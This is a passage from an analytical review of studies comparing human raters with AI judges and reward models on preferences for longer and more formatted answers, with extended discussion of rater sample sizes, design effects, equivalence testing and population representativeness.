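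| | Chose the longer reply (95% interval) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% (53.6–59.3%) | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2–59.0%) | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% (50.1–53.9%) | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7–60.6%) | 17.3 points |

The three AI judges averaged 11.9, slightly below the human figure of 12.9. Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges overvalue length more than people do, but they compare the human figure with 17.3, which is the figure for the most length-prone judge. Qwen's interval overlaps the human one, and only Gemini clearly differed from people, by favoring length less. The replies also came from different systems, and some from humans, so their content was not matched.

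*AudioJudge* (2025) looked only at pairs of spoken answers that human raters had scored as ties. Every AI judge it tested significantly favored the longer answer. This is better evidence that AI judges can favor length more than people do, since people had no overall preference in these pairs. But ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and people may favor longer answers in the other pairs.

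### The same judges with different people

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) offers the best clue to why the studies disagree. In it, the same four AI judges assessed two collections of answers to scientific questions. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons, judged by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA provided 169, judged by annotators from a pool of 31 who had PhDs or were working towards them.

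A separate regression for each group and judge controlled for citations and for a rough measure of how much content one answer had that the other lacked. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its length advantage grew by one standard deviation.

| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 | +11.1 | +11.2 |
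| Qwen3 | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic | 0.0 | +2.0 |

The figure for people on SciArena and both figures for Skywork-Critic are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The AI judges had much the same length preferences in the SciArena and ResearchQA data, but people's preferences differed between the two. A researcher with only the SciArena data would conclude that three of the four judges have a length preference that people lack, while one with only the ResearchQA data would conclude that people have a stronger length preference than any of the judges.

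Hou and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the annotators, the way the votes were collected and the answers being compared. The answers may matter a great deal, because SciArena includes 23 models and its regression accounts for some being better than others, while every pair in ResearchQA compares GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the regression has no term for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers and people preferred them for some other reason, the regression would attribute that preference to length. The human estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 13.9 to 29.0, but even the bottom of that range is far from the SciArena figure.

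Skywork-Critic is the only one of the four trained specifically to judge answers, which may be why length did not affect its judgments. The result shows that AI judges, like people, do not all share the same preferences.

### Agreement on individual pairs

On *AlpacaEval*, the GPT-4 judge matched the crowdworkers' majority verdict more often than a single crowdworker did (69.2% against 65.7%). This was possible because GPT-4 was more consistent. One of its verdicts differed from the majority of its other verdicts on the same pair 14.6% of the time, while one crowdworker differed from the majority of the others 34.3% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore match the majority more often than a crowdworker even if it shared fewer of the crowdworkers' reasons.

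AI judges do much worse on some other material. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI judges choose between answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Over 2,430 pairs, the judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445 (0 is chance level), but with people at only 0.128. The benchmark merges its human raters' labels into a single set, so it doesn't show how well people agreed with one another, and noisy labels may explain part of the judges' low agreement with people.

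A second benchmark, which draws on the same data as *PARIKSHA*, avoids this problem because three people scored each answer. AI judges' scores for whether an answer met the checkable requirements of the task had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's scores, close to the 0.47 between one person and another. The correlation for how acceptable the language was fell to 0.21 between judges and people, compared with 0.36 between people.

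People and AI judges both slightly favoured longer answers in *PARIKSHA*'s pairwise comparisons, but their scores for individual answers agreed rather weakly. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether length contributed to the disagreement. Sharing people's overall preference for longer answers is not enough to make an AI judge a substitute for a human rater.

### When only the length changes

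All the comparisons so far use answers that differ in many ways at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at a time. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write an answer to each, lengthen it and then shorten it again. They compared the lengthened version with the re-shortened one, following the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues described above.

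Three crowdworkers on the platform Prolific judged each pair. All lived in the US or UK and had passed a test for AI-related tasks. Each could make at most three judgments per study and had to explain every choice. The researchers compared their verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

A majority of the human raters favored the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models gave it the higher score in 60.1%. The AI judges also differed from the human raters, and length was one of the two features on which they differed most.

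People could declare a tie, and the reward models could not. The other 66.3% of the human results therefore covers every pair without a majority for the longer version, not only those where people preferred the shorter one. But the correlation between extra length and choice was 0.67 for the reward models and −0.09 for people, who showed practically no preference either way.

The crowdworkers in the *AlpacaEval* study may have chosen longer answers for their content, and people may not prefer longer answers when the content is equal. However, the rewriting was imperfect. In the paper's example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a stiff one of about 40 words, which adds some information by mentioning jogging, cycling and cortisol but is worse prose. A rater might reject it for the prose, while a good writer could have lengthened the original without making it worse. The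 raters were also more carefully selected than the Mechanical Turk workers, and having to justify each choice may have made them read more closely.

The reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to explain than Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. They argue that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data, but in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the preferred answer was longer in 44.6% and shorter in 51.6%. If that sample is typical, the training data had no majority of longer winners for the models to exaggerate. The models may have learned a subtler pattern, such as a link between length and quality on certain kinds of question.

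When comparing ordinary answers, people and AI judges both usually prefer longer ones, and neither group's preference is consistently stronger. There are exceptions. SciArena's researchers and Skywork-Critic showed no measurable preference for length, and the Claude model in *Judging the Judges* slightly preferred the shorter answer when the longer one added no facts. The evidence for a shared *bias* is much weaker. Only one study covered here lengthened answers and showed them to both groups, and it found that people did not favor the lengthened answers. It used just 100 pairs, but it is some evidence against the idea that padding sways people and AI judges equally.

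### When only the formatting changes

The evidence of a shared preference is stronger for formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same experiment with structure, comparing answers in list form with plainer versions. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and the human majority chose it about as often. The two disagreed in 12.6% of pairs. If each had independently chosen the structured answer 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed in about 19%, so they agreed somewhat more often than their shared preference for structure alone would produce.

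In the same experiment, with similar raters, people were largely indifferent to extra words but strongly favored extra structure.

The size of the preference probably depends on the setting. In the sample of training data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, close to the crowdworkers' 61% on *AlpacaEval*. The paper suggests that formatting stands out more when nothing else differs. The instructions may have contributed too, since they told raters to pay close attention to both content and formatting. In the appendix, the prompt for removing structure repeats the one for removing flattery, which is probably a copying mistake but leaves some doubt about how the researchers made the plainer versions.

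Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their AI judges valued bold text more than Chatbot Arena's visitors did, with estimates from 0.25 to 0.77. This is more convincing than their finding about length, because imperfect agreement tends to make people appear to value a feature more than the judge does, and this result goes in the opposite direction. However, bold text often appears in longer answers, and the regression may not have fully separated the two. On BigGen Bench, the estimates for a group of structural features were also positive for all six judges, but significant at the 5% level for only three.

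Bold text and lists may well differ here. On lists, GPT-4 leaned further than the crowdworkers on *AlpacaEval* (69% against 61%), but the reward models and people in the controlled experiment were about equal. For advice, Li and colleagues found good formatting among the three properties that people favored most, and it was not among GPT-4-Turbo's top three. The direction is more consistent than the strength, and it fits what Zhang and colleagues reported. (*Judging the Judges* also includes a human comparison on formatting, but with only 30 pairs.)

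People and models therefore seem to prefer structured answers even when the content is much the same, which supports the first of the five premises for formatting. It does not establish the second premise, that the preference is a bias, because none of these studies checked whether readers benefited more from the structured version.

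## What a small rater study can and cannot show

Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers chose structured answers about as often as reward models did. By contrast, a human study in *Judging the Judges*, by Sadman Kabir Soumik, found a gap between people and most AI judges. The study used pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. People chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concluded that those four judges have a bias that human readers don't share.

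The 57% comes from two people, one of whom was Soumik, so it is weak evidence that human labels are a reasonable standard for formatting or that comparing AI judges with people will reveal the judges' bias.

### Two annotators and 30 pairs

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs of answers to 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Soumik used 30 of the pairs for the human study. The annotators saw each pair in random order, with the markdown displayed as formatted headings and bullet points, and chose the answer they would prefer to read and use.

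| | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 63% | 37% | – |
| Annotator B | 50% | 50% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | – |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

A third annotator chose whichever answer came first in all 30 pairs, and Soumik excluded those verdicts. The exclusion was sensible and did not help the paper's conclusion. The order was random, so this annotator chose markdown 14 times. Including those verdicts would have lowered the human rate to 53% and widened the gap.

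The episode does illustrate the danger of mistaking raters who don't read the responses for raters with no preference. If people chose markdown 80% of the time when they read the responses, but a third of their verdicts were random clicks, the measured rate would be 70%. Careless raters therefore make people look less fond of formatting than they are, and make AI judges look more biased by comparison.

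Annotators A and B agreed on 16 of the 30 pairs (53%), and chance alone would produce about 50% agreement given their individual choice rates. Soumik takes this to mean that the choice is ambiguous for human readers. It could also mean that the two had firm but different tastes, or that they were partly guessing. Having them judge some pairs twice would have helped distinguish these explanations.

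Another problem is that Soumik, who knew what the study was testing, was one of the annotators. Random ordering stops an annotator from favoring a position, but it doesn't hide which answer has the bullet points. Without Soumik, the human sample would be one volunteer, whose rate was either 63% or 50%.

### Two ways to calculate the uncertainty

Soumik gives the 57% a 95% margin of about ±13 points. This treats the 60 verdicts as independent, like 60 coin tosses:

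1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 60) ≈ 0.13

The interval runs from about 44% to 69%. It would be appropriate if 60 different people had each judged one pair. It also makes some sense as a measure of how far these two annotators' combined rate might move if they judged other pairs of the same kind.

But the paper's conclusion is about human readers in general, and its sample includes only two. Their rates were 63.3% and 50.0%, which gives a standard deviation of 9.4 points and a standard error of 9.4/√2, or 6.7 points, close to the 6.4 points in the first calculation. But two readers provide almost no information about how much readers vary, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 12.7 and the margin of error becomes ±85 points. The resulting interval, −28% to 141%, includes every possible rate.

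Two people with identical preferences, each judging 30 pairs, would typically differ by about as much as these two did, so the difference doesn't show that people's preferences vary widely. Everyone may have the same mild preference, or some people may nearly always choose markdown while others nearly always choose prose. The results are consistent with both. Ten annotators with the same standard deviation would have reduced the margin of error to about ±7 points.

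### What the author's reply rescues

Soumik acknowledges that two annotators is a small sample, but argues that the finding holds because people would still be 27 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro even at the top of the ±13-point interval, which the paper rounds to 70%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most favorable example, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash is 20 points above that limit, Claude is 13 points above it, and Llama is only 3 points above it. Each AI judge's rate also comes from only 30 pairs. Even if all the verdicts are independent, the 17-point gap between Llama and the annotators has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +37 points, so the true gap could be zero.

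Ties make Llama's result harder still to interpret. Llama called seven pairs a tie, while the annotators recorded no ties. In the 23 pairs where Llama did choose, it chose markdown 22 times, or 96%. Depending on how one counts the ties, Llama is either barely distinguishable from the annotators or nearly as one-sided as Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Without ties, GPT-4o's rate is 57%, the same as the annotators'.)

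Two people can be enough to refute a claim about nearly everyone. If nearly everyone preferred markdown as strongly as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, it would be very surprising to find two people who chose it only 50% and 63% of the time. If fewer than 22% of people had preferences that weak, two people picked at random would both have them less than 5% of the time. These two were not picked at random, but they are still some evidence against the strongest version of the shared-bias claim.

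Soumik's two annotators cannot show what the average person prefers, so they cannot show how far the AI judges are from it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, a majority of the three raters chose the structured version in about 90% of pairs. Majorities exaggerate individual leanings, and three raters who each chose structure 80% of the time, independently of one another, would produce that figure. A rate of 80% is outside Soumik's 44–69% interval, but two annotators cannot rule it out for people in general, so the studies may not conflict.

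Even a precise human rate would not settle whether the AI judges are biased. Soumik treats the human rate as the standard, but a gap between the human and AI rates shows only that at least one group gives formatting the wrong weight, and it could be the human raters.

The paper's breakdown by topic is a reason for caution. Each judge's score is its share of markdown choices minus its share of prose choices. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both scored +1.00. On creative writing they scored +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real readability advantage in technical answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the human study confirms bias. People might show the same pattern, preferring markdown for a proof and prose for a story. The human study could not have detected this, because its 30 pairs, if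 evenly spread, gave only about six per topic.

### Variation between raters and between pairs

People differ in how much they like formatting, and pairs differ in how well formatting suits them. If R raters all judge the same I pairs, the uncertainty in their average has three parts:

variance of the average = V(raters)/R + V(pairs)/I + V(rest)/(R × I)

V(raters) is the variance between people's overall preferences, V(pairs) is the variance between pairs, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as slips and one person's liking for a particular answer. Soumik had two raters (R = 2) and 30 pairs (I = 30). Using 3,000 pairs would have nearly eliminated the terms for V(pairs) and V(rest), but the rater term would have stayed at half of V(raters), because only more raters can reduce it.

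The same thing happens with AI judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculated how reliable a benchmark could become with a single AI judge and an unlimited number of test items. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum reliability for four benchmarks ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. On three of them, two judges with 30 items were more reliable than one judge with any number of items.

Those ceilings came from a pool of nine judges. With only the six newest judges, the ceilings rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. The number of judges a study needs therefore depends on how much the judges differ, which a study with two raters cannot measure.

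### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a simple correction for repeated judgments by the same person. The design effect is the factor by which a study needs more verdicts because one rater's verdicts resemble each other:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per rater and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts from the same rater. If ρ is 0, every verdict counts in full. If ρ is 1, each rater always gives the same verdict, so a rater's 30 verdicts are worth only one. (The formula leaves out variation between pairs, so it works best when raters judge different pairs.)

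Even a ρ of 0.1 allows for large differences between people. If the average person chose markdown 57% of the time, individual rates would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and roughly two-thirds of people would fall between 41% and 73%.

With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so Soumik's 60 verdicts would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones. The margin of error would be about ±25 points, giving an interval from 32% to 81%. Both Gemini judges would still be clearly above that interval and Claude would be just above it, but Llama's 73% would fall inside. The strength of Soumik's reply therefore depends on ρ, which the study could not estimate.

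The correction also shows how large a study would need to be. Suppose the true rate is 57%, and we want an 80% chance of detecting that it isn't 50%, using the usual 5% significance level. With independent verdicts, the number needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.57 × 0.43))² / (0.57 − 0.50)² ≈ 400

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Multiplying by 3.9 gives about 1,550 verdicts, or 52 raters judging 30 pairs each. Other values of ρ give quite different answers:

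| ρ | Standard deviation of individual rates | Verdicts needed | Raters needed, at 30 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 400 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 975 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 1,550 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 2,700 | 91 |

Having each rater judge more pairs does not help much. At ρ = 0.1, a study would still need 44 raters if each judged 100 pairs, and 40 (400 × 0.1) even if each judged an unlimited number.

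Larger preferences are much easier to detect. Detecting a lean of 14 points from an even split, like the 64% preference for longer answers among AlpacaEval's 16 crowdworkers, takes about a quarter as many verdicts as detecting a lean of 7. A study large enough to detect a strong preference may therefore be too small to detect a mild one.

### How many raters per item

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of how to divide a fixed budget of human ratings between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to five sets of real labels, including ratings of toxic comments and of the safety of chatbot conversations. They then simulated one model whose responses followed the same distribution as people's and another with added noise, and checked how many ratings it took to show reliably that the first was better.

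For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. For the chatbot conversations, 500 ratings were enough to compare the full spread of opinion when 80 people rated each item. Comparing only the most common answer took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per item.

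Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. Korn and Welty (2026) likewise warn in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough.

The advice to use ten raters per item is about measuring the spread of opinion on each item when comparing models. It doesn't cover how many different people a study needs to estimate what people in general prefer, so it doesn't show that ten raters would have been enough for Soumik. The *Forest vs Tree* simulator also drew every response independently, so no simulated person carried a habit from one item to the next, and the design effect could not appear.

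Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, later corrected this by resampling real raters and keeping track of who had rated what. For the chatbot conversations, 123 people had each rated all 350. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept each rater's verdicts together. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

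The toxicity raters worked through batches of 20 comments. Keeping those batches intact raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and from 500 to 1,000 on others. The researchers tested only a few budget sizes, so these increases are rough, but they show that ignoring raters' habits can make a study look several times larger than it is. For ratings about length or formatting, ρ could be higher or lower.

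### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

The annotators' 57% is not significantly different from 50% (the p-value is about 0.3), but this does not show that people are indifferent to markdown. With 60 independent verdicts, a study would fail to detect a true rate of 57% about four times out of five, so a non-significant result was likely whether or not people had a mild preference.

Showing that raters are indifferent requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance the largest preference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. A common method uses two one-sided tests, one against the limit in each direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

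Suppose we count any rate between 40% and 60% as indifference. Even if all 60 verdicts are independent, the 90% interval for Soumik's annotators runs from 46% to 67%. Because it includes 50% and extends past 60%, the data neither show a preference nor rule out a substantial one. If people really were indifferent, a study would need about 215 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of showing it within these limits. With 28 raters, it would need about 835 verdicts if the correlation between verdicts from the same rater (ρ) is 0.1.

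Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They were studying whether AI judges change their scores when an answer's wording or presentation changes but its facts do not, so they had to check that their edits did not affect the answers' quality. One kind of edit slightly changed an answer's length, for instance by adding a few explanatory phrases.

Six computer science graduate students compared edited answers with the originals, and three of them rated each pair. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equivalent, the 250 pairs with altered length averaged 2.94 for overall quality. This was not significantly different from 3 (p = 0.086), but Xu and colleagues rightly point out that a nonsignificant difference is not evidence of equivalence. They also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 points, set in advance, and the average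 passed easily.

In an extension, three graduate students rated 250 pairs for each of four other edits. One edit added a note that most previous reviewers had disliked the answer. All the average ratings fell between 2.96 and 3.04 and passed the test. By contrast, the same kind of note lowered the average score given by one AI judge, Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.56 points on a ten-point scale.

An equivalence test is a better method than relying on a non-significant difference, but this one has the same weakness as Soumik's study. The p-values are below 0.00000001 because Xu and colleagues averaged the three ratings for each pair and treated the 250 pairs as the sample. This is strong evidence about how these three students would rate more pairs of the same kind, but for conclusions about graduate students, let alone readers in general, the sample size is only three. If the students' average ratings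 had a standard deviation of more than about 0.15 points, the lowest result, 2.96, would fail an equivalence test that treated the students as the sample.

Ratings can also cancel out in an average. Xu and colleagues' experiment used both lengthened and shortened answers. If the 250 pairs included both, a student who liked longer answers would rate some edits above 3 and others below it, and the average would be close to 3. In addition, the students were judging quality, and a reader can think two answers equally good and still prefer one.

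### When raters use AI

All these calculations assume that human verdicts come from humans. There is now good evidence that many crowdworkers use AI tools for written tasks.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on two crowdwork platforms in July and August 2025 about drones and privacy. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and found signs that AI had helped write at least one answer for under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not know for certain who had used AI, but detection errors seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. They found no use of AI agents that operate a web browser by themselves, which were not yet widely available.

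*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had experience collecting written answers, 44 had seen AI-written ones in their data. The share was higher among the most experienced (60%), which suggests that others may have missed some. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Both studies looked at written answers, and neither measured AI use in choosing between two responses. Clicking on a preference takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may be less tempted to use AI. But reading two long answers properly is slow, and a chatbot can compare them in seconds. Some projects also ask raters to justify their choices in writing, which gives them another reason to use one.

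If a share f of the "human" verdicts came from AI, the measured rate would be

(1 − f) × human rate + f × AI rate

Suppose people choose the formatted answer 57% of the time and AI chooses it 90% of the time. If AI made 10% of the judgments recorded as human, the measured human rate would be about 60%, a fairly small error. If AI made 80% of them, the measured rate would be 83%, and people and AI judges would appear to share a strong preference that came almost entirely from the AI. Recruiting more workers from the same platform would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

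Agreement between raters is a partial check on whether they took their answers from an AI. AlpacaEval's crowdworkers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, agreed with one another much less often than GPT-4 agreed with itself. If most of them had asked GPT-4, they would probably have agreed far more often. The check is not conclusive, because they could have used weaker models or different prompts. Soumik's two annotators agreed barely more often than chance, so there is no sign that both were copying the same AI.

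## Whether the preferences hold in wider populations

The third premise is that preferences found in small groups of raters also hold for other people, such as ordinary users and the contractors who label training data. AlpacaEval's 16 crowdworkers favored longer answers in 2023, and Soumik's study had two annotators. Testing the premise requires more raters and, more importantly, raters from these other groups.

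Whether crowdworkers' average preference matches that of people in general is a separate question from whether groups of people differ. Suppose crowdworkers and the general population both choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Every group in the population might choose it at that rate, but the average would also be 60% if half the population were under 40 and chose it 75% of the time while everyone else chose it 45% of the time. Conversely, a study that finds no difference between age groups may still have an unrepresentative average if it recruited unusual people of every age.

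### Why a larger sample is not enough

More than a million people have visited the voting website LMArena. A sample that large has very little random error, but its members' preferences can still differ greatly from the public's.

Suppose that 30% of adults are chatbot enthusiasts who choose the longer answer 70% of the time, and that everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. The average for all adults is then 56%. If enthusiasts make up 90% of a voting site's visitors, the site's average will be 68%, and collecting more votes from the same mix of visitors would not move it towards 56%.

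Researchers have two standard remedies. They can stratify, which means deciding in advance how many people to recruit from each group. They can also reweight, counting each group's result in proportion to its share of the population. Say a study has 800 raters under 40, who choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and 200 older raters, who choose it 50% of the time. The raw average is 62%. If the census shows that only 40% of adults are under 40, the reweighted average is

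0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56%

Each older rater now counts six times as much as a younger one, so the 1,000 raters give only roughly the precision that 500 would in a balanced sample.

Reweighting also works only if the older people who took part have the same preferences as those who didn't. If the 200 older raters are all chatbot enthusiasts, reweighting multiplies the influence of their unusual preferences by six. Adding education or income to the weights helps if those characteristics explain the difference between participants and non-participants. But the census doesn't record how often people use a chatbot, which may affect their preferences more than any characteristic in the census data.

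### Arena's votes

LMArena's votes are the largest body of public evidence on length and formatting. In 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, added length and three kinds of markdown to the regression behind the rankings (*Does style matter?*). In 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

| | 2024 | 2024, without length | 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
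| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.0039 |

To interpret these coefficients, we need to know the units. For each feature, the regression divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, (A − B)/(A + B). For length, A and B are numbers of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A difference of 20 tokens scores 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then "normalizes" the result. It doesn't define the word, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers.

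On that reading, if two models are equally strong and their answers match on everything else in the regression, the chance that an answer one unit longer will win is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2381)) ≈ 56%

The difference in length that one unit represents depends on the standard deviation. If it were 0.3, one unit would mean that one answer was almost twice as long as the other, and an answer three times as long would win about 60% of the time. The same conversion for headers gives a win rate of 50.7%, which is almost no preference.

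The regression addresses part of the omitted-quality problem by estimating a separate strength for each model, so a model that is better and also writes longer answers does not by itself inflate the length coefficient. The coefficient reflects how votes change when the length difference between two answers is larger or smaller than usual for those models. But a model's longer answers may also be more complete. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The 56% therefore measures a preference for length and whatever accompanies it, not a bias.

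The small markdown coefficients do not show that visitors are indifferent to formatting either. Longer answers tend to have more lists, so the effects of length and lists are hard to separate, and the list coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. The scaling is also crude, because an answer with one header and an answer with 20 get the same score when compared with an answer that has none. Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers strongly favored structure when little else differed, and Arena's visitors may do so too. The votes do suggest that formatting alone decides few ordinary comparisons, where the content also differs.

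The emoji coefficient is close to zero and slightly negative, which sits awkwardly with the emoji bias that Zhang and colleagues reported in human evaluators. Tone may explain some of the difference, because emojis probably appear mostly in cheerful answers and the regression could credit their appeal to the cheerfulness. In Chen and colleagues' data, answers that an AI model classed as "very positive" beat neutral ones 64% of the time. (That is a raw win rate, which doesn't allow for which models wrote the cheerful answers.)

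*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes Arena's voters as self-selected and anonymous. They choose what to ask and whether to vote. Without their ages, education or nationalities, nobody can reweight the votes to match another population. The length coefficient barely changed between the two analyses, so it seems to be stable among the site's users. *Arena-Rank*, the code LMArena released for computing its rankings, still includes a style-controlled leaderboard, though researchers dispute how well the correction works.

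### Another company's users

A better test of transfer is whether different people show the same preference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes such a test among registered users of the company's own chat application, which occasionally shows them two responses side by side during an ordinary conversation and asks which is better. Scale, which also sells training data, verifies its users and limits each to one account.

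The left-hand response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the side of the screen made no difference, about 13% of such comparisons were ties and the longer response won about 77% of the rest. But 2,000 tokens is around 1,500 English words, a far bigger gap than most readers choose between. The win rates are also not adjusted for other differences between the responses. One may have been a full report and the other a single paragraph.

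Scale AI also fitted a regression much like Arena's, which estimated a strength for each model. Preference rose with response length and richer formatting. OpenAI's o3, which often left its responses unformatted, moved from ninth place to fifth when Scale adjusted for markdown.

Preference also rose with loading time. Scale suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could be responsible. The second explanation deserves more weight because hardly anyone wants to wait. The missing factor may be some aspect of quality, which could inflate the length effect too.

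Scale's users are not typical of the public, and Arena's visitors probably aren't either. The median age of Scale's users is 31, 89% have been to college, and only 7% are 55 or older. They come from all over the world, with about a third in Asia. Scale does not report length or formatting effects separately by age, education or region, so its data can help show whether the preference transfers, but not whether it differs between these groups.

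Comparing datasets is a risky way to look for differences between populations. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) ran the same regression on each of three sets of votes, using only open-ended English questions whose two answers had similar meanings. Better "information presentation" significantly raised an answer's odds of winning in two of the sets, by 16% and 24%, but not in the third. They treat the datasets as different user populations, but the third set and one of the other two both come from Arena, so a feature's effect can be significant in one batch of votes from a site and not in another.

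### Seven languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences across seven languages. Fifteen experienced annotators and 12 AI judges assessed the same 2,205 pairs of answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group preferred the longer answer for overall quality.

| | People | AI judges (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| French | 78.0% | 71.1% |
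| Urdu | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Yoruba | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| English | 60.9% | 67.6% |
| Spanish | 58.4% | 71.8% |
| Norwegian | 58.3% | 67.8% |

People preferred the longer answer more often than not in every language, which is good evidence that this tendency is not limited to English speakers. The AI judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did in four languages and less strongly in three. The judges' averages also varied less, from 63% to 80%, compared with 58% to 87% for people. Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their two collections of scientific questions.

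We can't conclude from these figures that Hindi speakers like long answers more than Norwegians do. Fifteen annotators covered seven languages, an average of about two per language, and only one person labeled each pair, so one annotator's taste could move a language's figure. The annotators clearly had different habits. When judging which answer sounded more natural, they called 95% of the French pairs a tie but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs.

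Ties also distort the comparison of length preferences. The annotators rated a third of the Urdu pairs as ties for overall quality, against 2% of the Hindi pairs. Counting each tie as half a vote for the longer answer pulls the Urdu figure towards 50%. Excluding ties halves the gap between the languages, with the longer answer winning roughly 78% of the time in Urdu and 87% in Hindi.

The answers differed too, with GPT-4o-mini's Hindi answers averaging 298 words and a Mistral model's averaging 120. If GPT-4o-mini also wrote better Hindi, annotators would often have chosen the longer answer for reasons unrelated to its length. PARIKSHA, which also covered Indian languages, found only a slight preference for longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues say they cannot attribute the differences to language alone.

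Longer answers win more often among Arena's visitors, Scale's users and these annotators, as they did among the Mechanical Turk workers. Exceptions include the researchers who voted on SciArena. But the answers in all these comparisons also differed in content, so the shared preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias.

### Age groups

The largest study designed to represent a population is HUMAINE, by Petrova and colleagues. They recruited 23,404people in the US and UK through Prolific, with targets for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

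To rank the 28 models, the researchers estimated a baseline strength for each one and an adjustment for each group. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population:

population score = baseline + age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + political adjustment

(The full formula also scales the adjustments down.) The method corrects for having too many young people or too few Republicans. It assumes that the adjustments can be added together, so that being over 55 changes a model's appeal by the same amount for a Democrat as for a Republican. It does not correct for education, income or gender, or for including only people who had signed up to do online studies.

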